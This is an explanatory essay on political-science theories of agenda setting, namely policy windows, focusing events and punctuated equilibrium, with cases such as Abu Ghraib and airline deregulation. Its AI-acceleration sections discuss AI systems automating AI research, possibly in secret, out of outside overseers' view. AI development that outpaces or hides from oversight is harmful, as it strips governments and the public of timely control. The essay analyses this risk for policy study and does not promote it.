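# Focusing Events and Sudden Shifts in Government Attention: Would an AI Acceleration Be Noticed in Time?

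## Why do governments ignore growing problems and then act suddenly?

Agenda setting is the process by which a government comes to pay attention to some problems and not to others. Political scientists study it because governments often don't respond to problems as they grow. Officials may ignore a worsening problem for years while specialists warn about it, then hold hearings, appoint commissions and pass laws within weeks. Three American theories offer explanations: John Kingdon's account of policy windows, Thomas Birkland's theory of focusing events, and Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium. All three predate modern artificial intelligence (AI), but they bear on whether governments would notice in time if AI systems began to speed up AI research itself.

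### The warnings about Abu Ghraib

*A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) gives the example of Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad where American soldiers abused prisoners. It says policymakers had plenty of information about this side of the occupation of Iraq but treated it as irrelevant until the public saw photographs of the abuse in 2004. The vividness of the photographs led policymakers to give the issue more weight.

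Warnings about the treatment of detainees in Iraq began about three months after the invasion of March 2003. Amnesty International wrote to the head of the occupation authority in late June about rough handling of detainees, and again a month later about reports of torture, according to *Early Warnings Missed*, a Los Angeles Times timeline of the case. Red Cross monitors visited Abu Ghraib in October and reported abuses to the military police commander there. On 1 November the Associated Press distributed a story based on interviews with former detainees, but few newspapers seem to have printed it. In January 2004 Joseph Darby, a soldier at the prison, gave military investigators a disc of photographs. Three days later the US command in Baghdad announced an investigation in a single paragraph.

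*Missed Signals* (Ricchiardi, 2004) traced how the American press covered that paragraph. The New York Times ran 367 words on page 7, NBC ran a 41-word item, and the Washington Post and USA Today ran nothing. Within a week CNN reported that soldiers had posed for photographs with partly unclothed prisoners (Cirillo and Ricchiardi, 2004, *Abu Ghraib Time Line*), but the story still faded. In March, Major General Antonio Taguba gave Army commanders a report documenting "sadistic, blatant, and wanton criminal abuses".

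On 28 April the CBS programme *60 Minutes II* broadcast the photographs. Five days later, according to a Fox News timeline, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Pentagon officials to testify. On 7 May Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld appeared before the armed services committees of both chambers. He apologised, said he was seeking a way to compensate the victims, and announced that a group of former senior officials would report on the investigations within 45 days. The photographs had led to much more in nine days than written warnings had in ten months.

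Rumsfeld (2004), in *Testimony of Secretary of Defense Donald H. Rumsfeld*, admitted that he had failed to see how important it was to take the allegations of abuse to the highest levels when they first surfaced. In an interview after the hearing, he said he had known of the abuse since January and had known that photographs existed, but had not studied them until shortly before the public saw them. Hirsch (2004), in *Editor's Column*, quotes "Words don't do it" as his explanation.

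The case is a little more complicated than Jones and Baumgartner's short version of it. Army commanders opened a criminal investigation in January and had charged six soldiers by 20 March, well before the broadcast. The neglect was higher up, and in Congress it was partly due to ignorance. Ike Skelton, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that nobody had informed its members and that he had never seen the January press release. He added that Rumsfeld had briefed them on Iraq on the day of the broadcast without mentioning the matter (transcript in House Armed Services Committee, *Operations and Reconstruction Efforts in Iraq*, 2004). Editors told Ricchiardi that official secrecy had hampered them too, and that the pictures confirmed what they had been unable to verify. The photographs therefore supplied proof as well as drama, and we cannot tell from one case which mattered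 more.

### Why attention is scarcer than information

The committee's Republican chairman, Duncan Hunter, defended Rumsfeld at the same hearing. He said the secretary oversaw some 2.5 million people, two wars and a budget of more than $400 billion, and that it would have been irresponsible of him to drop everything in January to look into the abuse personally. Leonard Downie, executive editor of the Washington Post, gave Ricchiardi a similar excuse for his newspaper, saying that there was a lot to cover in Iraq and that pursuing one story meant taking reporters off others. Whether or not these are good excuses, they describe the constraint Jones and Baumgartner start from, which is that attention to one problem leaves less for others.

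Jones and Baumgartner argue that the usual problem in politics is too much information, whereas economists often treat information as scarce and costly to find. Interest groups, think tanks and government agencies all want to influence decisions, and any that stays silent gives its rivals more influence. Congress has also created its own sources, such as the Congressional Budget Office, so that members need not rely on figures from the president's staff. The political scientist Richard Hall described policy information on Capitol Hill as "abundant, perhaps embarrassingly rich". With so much information, attention is scarce, a point Jones and Baumgartner take from Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make decisions.

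A government with hundreds of thousands of employees can attend to many problems at once, but it can make few large policy changes at once. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005), a book on how American government sets its priorities, uses Simon's distinction between parallel and serial processing. An organisation works in parallel when it divides its tasks among specialised units that all run at once. The Postal Service delivers the mail whatever the Energy Department is doing, and congressional committees study dozens of subjects in the same week. But a specialised unit mostly carries on with its existing policy. A large change needs the president, the leaders of Congress or the courts, and they work serially, taking up major questions more or less one at a time. Delegating more work does not remove the limit, because leaders must then spend time supervising the people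 they delegated it to.

A warning that might lead to action in a quiet month may therefore be ignored when governments are busy with other problems. For this reason, Jones and Baumgartner reject the idea that governments act once a problem passes a fixed level of severity. The level changes, and governments sometimes act forcefully on weak evidence, as in their example of the invasion of Iraq over "weapons of mass destruction".

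Leaders also don't compare problems systematically. Jones and Baumgartner observe that more Americans died in traffic accidents in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than in the attacks themselves, yet most people would recoil from a proposal to move money from homeland security to road safety. Officials judge the state of the world from an informal mix of sources, giving some a lot of weight and others none. While they give a source no weight, their view of the world can become less accurate without their noticing. When they finally have to face the facts they neglected, they make a large correction and often overshoot. Jones and Baumgartner interpret the history of counter-terrorism this way. Before September 2001, intelligence officials were very worried about al-Qaeda, but the National Security Council found it hard to believe that a group without the resources of a state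 could mount a major attack. Afterwards, agencies across the government rushed to make terrorism a priority.

This sort of neglect looks more foolish in hindsight than it was, because people remember the warnings that came true. An official who had acted on every equally good warning would have had time for nothing else. Jones and Baumgartner regard the pattern as unavoidable in any complex institution, and they judge political systems by the errors they eventually correct.

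### Attention, salience and policy change

From here on, the *agenda* means the short list of problems that officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. *Attention* means the time and effort they spend on a problem. Scholars can count traces of it, such as congressional hearings. Jones and Baumgartner's Policy Agendas Project sorts by subject every congressional hearing held between the end of the Second World War and the end of the twentieth century.

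*Salience* is how high people rank an issue against others, which is different from how worried they say they are about it. Pollsters measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. A voter who tells a pollster that AI alarms her may still answer "prices" when asked for the most important problem. AI then has low salience for her despite her worry, and a politician seeking her vote has more reason to talk about prices. *Policy change* is a change in what the government has committed to do, through a law, regulation, budget or order.

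An event changes something outside government only if it wins attention, the attention leads to a decision, and the decision has an effect. The Abu Ghraib broadcast won attention within days, and some decisions followed quickly, such as the appointment of the review group. But whether American forces then treated prisoners better depends on training, supervision and much else that hearings can't settle.

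The steps from event to attention, from attention to decision, and from decision to effect can each fail on their own. Jones and Baumgartner write that in the American system it is fairly easy to get a hearing but can be extraordinarily hard to get action, because a proposal must then survive votes in two chambers and the scrutiny of a president. Attention also doesn't determine what a government will decide. The attacks of September 2001 put terrorism on the agenda of governments around the world, but those governments chose different policies. Theories of agenda setting deal mainly with the first two steps, while a large separate literature on implementation covers the third.

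### Three explanations

Kingdon (1984) tried to explain why an idea that has been around for years suddenly gets serious attention. In his account, problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely separately and come together only for short periods, which he called policy windows. He built on the 1972 "garbage can" model, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers drift through an organisation and meet partly by accident. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, credits Kingdon's framework with explaining why the agenda can look random and still follow a pattern. Signé says the framework's main limit is that Kingdon concentrated on how issues reach the agenda and left it largely to later scholars to explain why so many go no further.

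Birkland studied a narrower subject, focusing events, which are sudden, uncommon and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time. He wanted to know why some of them change the agenda while others pass. He found that such an event does not automatically open a policy window. In Signé's summary, much depends on the policy field, on how clear the event's causes and harms are, and on whether organised groups are ready to use it. The Abu Ghraib broadcast fits the definition for Congress and the public, who saw the pictures at the same time, but not for the Pentagon, which had held them since January.

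In the early 1990s, Baumgartner and Jones began publishing work on why policy in most fields hardly moves for long periods and then changes a great deal at once. They called this pattern "punctuated equilibrium", a term the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had used for species that stay stable and then change in bursts. Baumgartner and Jones attributed much of the stability to policy monopolies, small sets of institutions and interests that control both an issue and the accepted way of describing it. American officials in the 1950s saw civilian nuclear power as progress, but by the 1960s people had begun to connect it with environmental danger, unsafe workplaces and the spread of nuclear weapons. Specialists had often known of such drawbacks earlier, but their knowledge had not influenced the debate. Once opponents change how an issue is described and find a more receptive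 court, committee or agency, the old arrangement can collapse quickly. Baumgartner and Jones later added friction, the difficulty of noticing, agreeing and deciding, which holds back a response until pressure has built up.

The three theories overlap, and a single episode can illustrate all of them. They differ mainly in focus, with Kingdon emphasising the moment when a problem, a ready solution and a favourable political mood come together, Birkland the event itself, and Baumgartner and Jones the long quiet period before it.

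### AI acceleration as a test

AI acceleration means a speed-up in AI progress caused by AI systems doing a growing share of AI research. That research consists of fairly ordinary tasks, such as proposing hypotheses, writing experiment code, fixing bugs and assembling training data. If an AI system does some of these tasks faster than people can, the company that owns it may build a better system sooner, and the better system can take over more of the tasks. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme form of this loop in 1964 and called it an "intelligence explosion".

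The early part of the loop is already in place. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, attended by researchers from the leading companies, officials and forecasters. Participants confirmed that the companies use their best models to help build the next ones. One employee described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. Participants disagreed widely about whether the loop would keep accelerating or stall at a bottleneck, but they broadly agreed that extreme acceleration is possible. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, evidence on whether today's partial automation is already speeding up AI development overall was still limited in August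 2026.

Such an acceleration matters for theories of attention because it could be both fast and hard to notice. Companies often use a new model in their own research before releasing it to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that competition may lead companies to release less and keep more of their best systems to themselves. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which enormous acceleration happens in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company. A jump in the speed of research injures nobody on the day it happens and may leave nothing to photograph, whereas at Abu Ghraib people had already suffered and an investigator had a disc of photographs.

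An AI acceleration also does not fully fit Jones and Baumgartner's premise that information is plentiful, because there are many warnings about AI but far fewer measurements. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. But outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose, which Toner and colleagues call patchy. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper proposing better metrics, points out that the existing data come mainly from tests of what models can do, which may not reflect how much of the actual work they have taken over. A legislator could therefore receive more warnings than she can read and still lack the measurement she needs to judge which to believe.

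The theories differ on what might happen next. Scholars in Kingdon's tradition say a sudden change in an indicator (a regularly tracked measure such as a death rate or a test score) can draw officials to a problem, so an accident may not be necessary. Birkland's theory offers little guidance on a danger that has not yet produced an event. Jones and Baumgartner's model suggests a long delay followed by an outsized correction. IFP similarly worries that if serious harm appears before governments have prepared, frightened voters may push them into crude measures, such as a general ban on AI data centres.

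## How does a problem reach the top of a government's agenda?

Kingdon built on the garbage can model, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen developed from a study of universities. They argued that universities and many other complex organisations are "organised anarchies", whose members often don't know what they want, don't fully understand how the organisation works, and take part in decisions only some of the time. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis add shortage of time to this list in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, a 2024 guide to research in Kingdon's tradition. When a decision comes up, people bring whatever concerns them at the time, as if throwing it into a garbage can. A professor who wants a new institute may present it one year as the remedy for falling enrolment and the next year for a poor ranking.

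Kingdon thought Washington might work in a similar way. Each summer from 1976 to 1979, he held interviews with people involved in federal health and transport policy, including civil servants, congressional staff, lobbyists, journalists and academics, for a total of 247. In the archive of his data, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies, 1976, 1977, 1978, 1979*, Kingdon (2011) explains that he took notes instead of taping because he believed a microphone would make people less candid. He counted a problem as prominent only if the interviewee raised it unprompted, which gave him a crude but direct record of what people had on their minds. He and his assistants also compiled 23 case studies.

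Kingdon interviewed fewer people than Mucciaroni reports in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, which puts the number at more than 240. Kingdon went back to the same people year after year, and in 1979 he spoke only to people he had interviewed before. His sample was not random, and it covered two policy fields in one government.

Kingdon's theory, now known as the multiple streams framework, describes three largely separate processes that he called "streams". In the problem stream, officials come to believe that some conditions need action. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, pressure from organised interests and shifts in public mood.

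### How a condition becomes a problem

Governments put up with many bad conditions. In Kingdon's terms, a condition becomes a problem only when people believe that the government should do something about it. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *From policy theory to application*, describe how officials learn of such conditions through indicators, focusing events and feedback.

An indicator, such as the unemployment rate or an index of housing costs, attracts attention mainly when it changes. Kingdon used "focusing event" more loosely than Birkland later did, to include powerful symbols and officials' personal experiences. In Arkansas, for instance, leading politicians' own obesity-related health problems influenced their view of childhood obesity as a problem. Feedback is information about existing government programmes. It may come from a formal evaluation or from the staff who administer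 a programme, and it matters most when it shows that the programme is not achieving its purpose.

People have to interpret this information. The political scientist Åsa Knaggård uses the term "problem broker" for a person who tries to persuade officials that a condition is a public problem. Brokers compete with each other, and a dramatic event does not guarantee that any of them will succeed. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out in *Multiple streams analysis* that Kingdon thought a major event might not hold attention for long unless it reinforced a worry "already in the back of people's minds".

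Herweg and colleagues argue that politicians are much more likely to respond to an indicator if it threatens their re-election. Gerhard Schröder's first German government had promised to cut unemployment to a specific number, and the jobless figures were public all along. Yet it took up the issue only about six months before the next election was due, when Schröder seems to have believed that he would lose office if he did nothing.

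Officials are also reluctant to dwell on problems that they think nobody can solve. Cairney and Zahariadis suggest that attention may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. If so, even an accurate warning is unlikely to get lasting attention without a workable proposal.

### How a proposal survives

Kingdon found that the solution often came before the government identified the problem. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, explains that major proposals take years or decades to develop, while attention jumps quickly from one issue to the next, so by the time officials want to act, it is too late to start from nothing.

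The work goes on in a policy community, a loose network of civil servants, congressional staff, academics, consultants and analysts for interest groups. They circulate papers, testify at hearings, draft bills and talk over lunch. Kingdon compared the ideas in such a community to molecules in a "primeval soup", where they combine, change and mostly disappear. Much of the work of an idea's sponsors is what he called softening up, or getting colleagues used to an idea that at first seemed strange or extreme.

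Proposals that survive tend to meet several criteria, which Cairney and Zahariadis take from Kingdon's book. Specialists must believe that the proposal would work in practice and find it compatible with their values. Its expected cost must be tolerable, which often means that only a slimmed-down version gets through. The public, or the part of it that matters most for the issue, must be likely to accept it, and elected politicians must seem reasonably open to it. The same idea can pass more easily in one industry than in another. Zahariadis found that technical feasibility was less of an obstacle to British privatisation in telecoms than in rail.

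A proposal may outlast the problem that first justified it. One of Kingdon's examples is federal support for urban mass transit. Its advocates promoted it first to relieve traffic congestion, then to reduce pollution, and after the oil crisis to save energy. They weren't necessarily cynical, since buses and trains may well help with all three problems. But it would be a mistake to read the final law as designed for the energy problem.

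### Mood, interests and turnover

Kingdon used "national mood" to mean that a large number of people in the country were thinking along similar lines. In his theory, what officials believe the public thinks matters more than what it actually thinks, and officials can be wrong. Zohlnhöfer's study of the German labour reforms, which relied mostly on memoirs, found that key politicians had misjudged the mood. Politicians may also listen selectively. Signé describes research by Schiff (2024) on social media and the American Congress, which found that public attention to AI led congressional attention when people discussed its economic side, but not when they discussed its ethics.

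Kingdon found that organised interests tend to block or amend proposals already on the agenda and seldom set it themselves. Officials weigh up the groups on each side of an issue, and may decide it isn't worth pursuing if the opponents seem stronger.

A new president, minister or legislative majority can suddenly change all this by bringing different priorities. Herweg and colleagues think a proposal doesn't need a majority at this stage, only the support of one well-placed politician, such as the responsible minister, who is willing to put a majority together.

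### Windows and the people who use them

A policy window can open in the problem stream when an indicator worsens, a programme visibly fails or an event occurs, provided that officials consider it relevant. It can also open in the politics stream after an election, a reshuffle or a change in the national mood. Some windows are predictable, because elections and budgets are scheduled and some American programmes expire on a fixed date unless Congress renews them. Others, such as those opened by an accident or a sudden resignation, are unpredictable.

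*Coupling* is Kingdon's word for joining a problem, a proposal and a political opportunity, and the people who do it are policy entrepreneurs. They may be politicians, officials, lobbyists or academics, but they all spend time, money or reputation on an idea. Kingdon thought that successful ones had a claim to a hearing (through expertise, a following or high office), good connections, skill in negotiation and, above all, persistence. In an interview quoted in *The opening of a policy window* (Crossley, 2022), an analyst told him that people who want change are like "surfers waiting for the big wave", who miss it if they aren't ready to paddle.

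Cairney thinks this image suits the American federal government better than smaller systems, where entrepreneurs can sometimes do more to create their own opportunities. He prefers to compare a window to a space launch. The controllers can have the rocket ready but can't choose the weather, and they will abort the launch unless every condition is right.

Coupling can start from either a problem or a proposal. After a bad accident, officials have a problem and look for a proposal. The winners of an election may already have a proposal and look for a problem that justifies it.

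Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. The Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, summarises Kingdon's reasons. People may believe that the government has dealt with the problem, or that the effort is making no progress, and stop investing in it. The crisis may pass, or a key supporter may leave office. Sometimes the participants can't agree on a single proposal in time.

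An issue may have to pass through more than one window. A 2015 paper by Herweg, Christian Huß and Zohlnhöfer separates an agenda window, which produces a proposal, from a later decision window, in which politicians must assemble the votes to adopt it. Signé reports that Øvald (2024) revised this account, finding that the agenda window produces only a commitment to act. Most of the policy's content then depends on bargaining among politicians, who may not be the people who campaigned for the issue, so an entrepreneur can win the government's attention and still lose control of what it does.

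### Transport deregulation

Deregulation was one of the transport issues Kingdon followed in the late 1970s. When he began his interviews, federal agencies still decided which airlines and trucking companies could operate between American states and supervised their prices.

The proposal to stop doing this was already old. Since the 1960s, economists had argued that regulation protected companies from competition and kept prices high. They could point to airlines that flew only within California, outside the authority of the Civil Aeronautics Board, and charged much less than regulated airlines on similar routes. The idea was therefore well developed and supported by some evidence, and it would cost the government little.

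Inflation made deregulation attractive. Fuel prices rose sharply in the mid-1970s, and politicians wanted to be seen doing something about the cost of living. The price figures were enough to make deregulation look useful, without a crash or scandal. Conservatives could support it as a reduction in government and liberals as a benefit to consumers.

In 1975 President Gerald Ford sent Congress bills to loosen the regulation of airlines and trucking, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the Civil Aeronautics Board. After winning the 1976 election, Jimmy Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to chair the board. Kahn began relaxing its rules, which left the airlines to choose between a new law and an unpredictable regulator. Congress deregulated the airlines in October 1978. Kennedy and Kahn fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs.

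Trucking was harder to deregulate because both the trucking companies and the Teamsters union opposed the change. But farmers, manufacturers and other businesses that shipped goods by truck had joined liberal consumer groups to push for it, according to Mucciaroni, who draws on a study by Dorothy Robyn. The airline law also helped, because it established a principle and politicians learned from it that they could defeat a regulated industry. Kingdon called this effect a spillover, in which success on one issue opens a window for a similar one. Congress passed the trucking law in 1980.

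### A version that researchers can test

Kingdon wrote in metaphors, which his followers have tried to turn into a testable claim. Herweg and colleagues use a 2017 version, in which a change in the agenda becomes more likely if a policy window opens, the streams are ready for coupling and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. Their guide sets out what evidence a researcher would need to find.

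| Condition | Evidence that it holds |
|---|---|
| The problem stream is ready | An indicator, event or feedback reached officials, and a problem broker framed the condition as a problem |
| The policy stream is ready | At least one available proposal meets the criteria for survival |
| The politics stream is ready | A key politician supports the proposal and is willing to build a majority |
| A window is open | Officials consider a new indicator, event or piece of feedback relevant, or the government, parliament or national mood has changed |
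| An entrepreneur is active | Someone is investing time, energy, money or reputation in moving the issue up the agenda |

This is a clear improvement, but some of the conditions overlap. Much the same evidence can show both that the problem stream is ready and that a window has opened in it. A politician's willingness to fight for a proposal counts as evidence that the politics are favourable, although politicians sometimes fight for lost causes. Because the hypothesis is about likelihood, no single case can refute it. Testing it properly would take many cases, including a good number in which nothing happened.

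A 2016 review by Michael Jones and colleagues found 311 applications of the framework from the preceding decade and a half, covering at least 65 countries. DeLeo and colleagues repeated the review for 2014 to 2022 and found 3,459 articles in English that cited Kingdon or the main summaries of his theory, but only 334 that were described in their abstracts as applying or testing it. The number of such articles rose from 19 in 2014 to 59 in 2022. About half of the 334 were on health or governance, and technology was not among the six largest fields.

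According to Herweg and colleagues, the reviews show that most scholars who use the framework do not test its hypotheses. The 2016 review also found that they use the same terms without agreeing on definitions. The theory's spread to so many countries shows that researchers find it useful for describing how a decision was made, which is weaker evidence for the theory than a successful prediction.

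### How well the theory stands up to criticism

Mucciaroni doubts that the streams are as separate as Kingdon claimed. In the trucking case, a worsening problem changed the politics, because expensive fuel gave businesses and consumer groups a reason to work together. Experts also design their proposals with politicians' goals in mind. Mucciaroni prefers a model of how a change in one stream causes changes in the others, which would make outcomes look less like luck.

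Some recent work supports him. Signé describes a model by Khan and colleagues (2025) in which a fourth, "social" stream of media, public opinion and social movements constantly influences the other three. He also cites Khanal and colleagues (2025), who call large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs". They can promote some problems over others, offer their own platforms as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research, so they have less need to wait for the streams to meet.

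Defenders of the theory reply that the streams need only be largely independent, and that Kingdon allowed for some connections between them. Cairney and Zahariadis add that people often develop solutions for unrelated reasons, such as justifying their organisation's work or helping someone get elected, and that the work takes far longer than attention lasts. Politicians who want a solution immediately cannot speed up ten years of drafting and persuasion. The reply is convincing for proposals but weaker for problems and politics. Herweg and colleagues themselves judge an indicator's importance partly by whether politicians fear losing an election over it, which makes politics part of the problem stream.

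Critics also complain that the terms are too loose. In *Kingdon à la Carte*, Howlett, McConnell and Perl warn against confusing a metaphor with a model, because a vivid image can get in the way of testable theory. A review of research on the European Union found that every study defined the politics stream differently, which makes their results almost impossible to compare. The guides by Herweg and colleagues and by DeLeo and colleagues are the main response, and they solve much of the problem if people follow them. But coupling, the central step, remains vague. Herweg and colleagues give the example of a study of compulsory exercise in Alberta schools, which describes the streams in detail but covers the coupling in one sentence, saying in effect that a doctor who believed in exercise became the minister and used his power.

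The theory also leaves out much of what keeps an issue off the agenda for decades. Mucciaroni points out that American governments long ignored poverty because people believed it was the fault of the poor or that nothing could be done about it. Such beliefs, and institutions that favour some proposals over others, change much more slowly than the public mood or the ministers in office. Kingdon knew they mattered but did not build them into his model, so Mucciaroni considers the model better at explaining when an agenda changes than why.

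The most damaging criticism is that the theory works only in hindsight. Once a law has passed, a researcher can always find a problem someone had recognised, a proposal someone had ready and a political climate that allowed it. Mucciaroni goes further and calls the whole model unfalsifiable, because decision-makers would hardly give an issue serious attention if they saw no problem in it.

The best answer is to study windows that opened without leading to policy change. Zahariadis did this for the 1993 privatisation of British Rail. He examined six earlier windows between 1974 and 1992, four opened by politics and two by problems, and the comparison showed that much depended on the entrepreneurs' position and strategy. Monoka Venters and colleagues attributed the failure of the Nixon administration's idea of a national sales tax for education to unfavourable politics.

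Herweg and colleagues found few studies of this kind, so nobody knows how often a window opens with everything in place and the agenda still doesn't change. While an issue is still undecided, an analyst can use the theory as a checklist to find out whether a workable proposal exists now and whether a powerful politician wants it, but she can't use it to predict when a window will open.

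## What makes an event focus attention on a problem?

Kingdon saw that officials often need a push, such as a disaster, before they take a problem seriously, but he did not investigate why some disasters have this effect and others don't. Reda's University at Albany article, *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy*, reports that Thomas Birkland took up that question partly because he grew up in Alaska, where the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) was the first comprehensive study of such events, and it covered earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

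### Birkland's definition

Birkland defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that people can reasonably describe as harmful or as a sign of possible greater harm. The harm falls, or could fall, mainly on one area or community. The event also becomes "known to policy makers and the public virtually simultaneously" (Birkland's book, quoted in *During Disaster* by DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021).

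Suddenness produces what the economist Anthony Downs called "alarmed discovery", when many people realise at about the same time that a problem exists. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, explains that the event must be unexpected for elected officials, general reporters and the wider public. It need not surprise specialists. Seismologists, for example, know that California will have more earthquakes, but they can't say on which day. DeLeo and colleagues point out that suddenness can also protect the people in charge, who can blame chance instead of their own mistakes if they persuade others that nobody could have foreseen the event.

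Rarity makes an event newsworthy, and Birkland suspects that events which become frequent may stop drawing attention. But people can easily dismiss an isolated event as a fluke. In Kingdon's interviews with transport specialists, every mention of aviation accidents came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crash in Chicago a few months later looked like a trend. DeLeo and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by O'Donovan, which found that single events tend not to open a policy window and that accumulated experience matters more. An event may therefore draw the most attention when it is rare enough to shock people but resembles another recent one closely enough to worry them.

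The third part of the definition covers warnings as well as damage, so an accident that kills nobody can qualify if it shows what might have happened. Somebody still has to make a plausible case that the event reveals something bad. This is easy after a mass shooting or a factory explosion, because there are victims and pictures, but harder when the damage is hidden or only probable.

Plane crashes get more attention than car crashes because their harm is concentrated. Road accidents kill more people in total, but only a few at a time and all over the country. A single airliner crash can kill hundreds in one place, which is why Birkland, following Kingdon, expects more focusing events in aviation than on the roads. Concentrated harm also gives victims a reason to organise, because they have something in common, such as a town or an occupation.

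Companies and agencies normally hear of trouble in their own field first, which gives them time to prepare an explanation, quietly fix the fault or decide what to publish. They lose that head start when everyone learns of an accident at the same time, and they must defend themselves while their critics are already on television. A head start is usually an advantage, though the Pentagon still defended itself poorly after holding the Abu Ghraib photographs for three months. Because of this advantage, Birkland also excludes events that one side can plan, such as a protest rally, from his definition of focusing events.

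He calls these events "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention they will attract. He looked for effects in the two years after an event, though he accepts that some fade much sooner and others take longer. The word "potential" also keeps the theory from being circular. If researchers counted only events that had attracted attention, it would be true by definition that focusing events attract attention. By selecting events for their features instead, they can include disasters that politicians ignored and ask what was different about them.

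### Why Birkland narrowed Kingdon's idea

Kingdon's broader category included symbols and officials' personal experiences. One symbol was the CAT scanner, an expensive medical imaging machine that came to represent the rising cost of American health care. Birkland argues that researchers should stop calling such things focusing events because they don't happen at a definite time and place, which makes it hard to compare attention before and after. Campaigners create and spread symbols constantly, and an official's illness or bereavement is better understood as a motive for becoming a policy entrepreneur.

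He also thinks symbols and disasters work differently. Kingdon himself wrote that a symbol catches on because it sums up something people already vaguely sense. A disaster can force an issue onto the agenda even when powerful people would rather keep it off.

Other theories are less strict than Birkland's definition. DeLeo and colleagues note that the advocacy coalition framework, which explains policy through competition between long-lasting alliances, counts recessions and shifts in public opinion as shocks. Scholars of punctuated equilibrium have included important court rulings. Birkland's definition is easier to test because fewer things satisfy it, but it leaves out some that clearly capture attention, including slow crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

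Events and symbols aren't entirely separate either. Birkland now argues that large events become symbols, and he cites Megan Warnement's research on how this happened to Hurricane Katrina. An event has a date and a location, but people can give a symbol whatever meaning suits their aims. The narrow definition therefore works best for the first days or weeks after an event, and less well for later arguments about what it meant.

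### What the *After Disaster* studies measured

Birkland wanted to know which features of an event make people pay more attention to it. He measured the change in the size of the agenda around each event and compared it with the event's characteristics. In a guest lecture at MIT, Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, summarised what he called the "political model", which can be written as:

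*change in attention = f(media coverage, damage and deaths, scope, mobilisation, tone)*

The *f* means only that attention depends on the items in brackets. Scope is how many people the event might reasonably affect. Mobilisation refers to who joins the discussion, and tone to their attitudes towards policy. The first three items concern the event and its coverage, while the last two concern the people who respond to it. The last two would add little if governments reacted only to the severity of a disaster.

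The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, and tone mattered more for earthquakes. Birkland attributed this to there being more "politics" in earthquakes, because people have competing ideas about how to reduce the damage. In a passage of the book that Reda quotes, Birkland also did not find that events affecting many people put more pressure on elected officials than events affecting few, contrary to a common assumption about democracy.

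He also studied congressional testimony. Witnesses who referred to a particular earthquake talked mainly about disaster relief, while those who didn't talked mainly about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mainly about relief whether or not they referred to a particular storm. So although a disaster increases attention, it may draw it away from prevention, even in a field where specialists have worked on prevention for years.

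Birkland has pointed out two limitations of these studies. His models measured how much people discussed a problem but not what they said about it. Researchers also tend to choose fields that are prone to disasters, which makes events look more important than they are in policy as a whole. The findings are most useful for explaining why one disaster attracts more attention than another. We can't use them to estimate what share of all policy problems reach the agenda through such events.

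### How groups respond to an event

In a 1998 article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland examined how disasters change the balance of power between interest groups. *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting* (Mowl, 2005), a student paper for an MIT course, summarises Birkland's reasons for thinking that disasters help groups that want change. Greater attention tends to bring more criticism of existing policy, dominant groups have less time to present the event in a favourable way, and campaigners can use the event to recruit members, organise protests and attract publicity.

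A campaign group may present the same evidence and proposal for years while only a subcommittee and a few officials listen. A disaster can move the issue from these specialists to the president or the leaders of Congress. The group can then argue that the disaster happened, or was worse, because the government had rejected its proposal. This is a much stronger argument than a warning about what might happen.

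The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider described this as expanding the scope of a conflict. The weaker side in a dispute has reason to bring in more people, because it is losing among those already involved. The stronger side has reason to contain the dispute, so it may describe the event as a freak accident, discuss the problem only in general terms, or delay until the alarm fades and people start to think about what a solution would cost.

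Birkland gives the example of the National Rifle Association, the main American gun lobby. After a school shooting, the association and its allies say that it is wrong to exploit a tragedy for political gain and that hasty laws are bad laws. Whatever the merits of these arguments, delay helps defenders of existing policy, because campaigners for change have to win before attention falls.

Mobilisation can also produce a stalemate. DeLeo and colleagues observe that on bitterly contested issues, rival groups may flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem to crowd out others. School shootings get a great deal of attention in the United States but seldom lead to new policy.

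### Earthquakes and hurricanes

Earthquakes and hurricanes can cause similar damage, but American governments have responded to them very differently. California passed laws on school buildings after the Long Beach earthquake of 1933. After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, it passed laws on fault zones and hospital safety and created a seismic safety commission. Congress established a national earthquake programme in 1977. It did not create an equivalent for windstorms until 2004, when it copied the earthquake programme and added the new programme to a bill renewing the old one.

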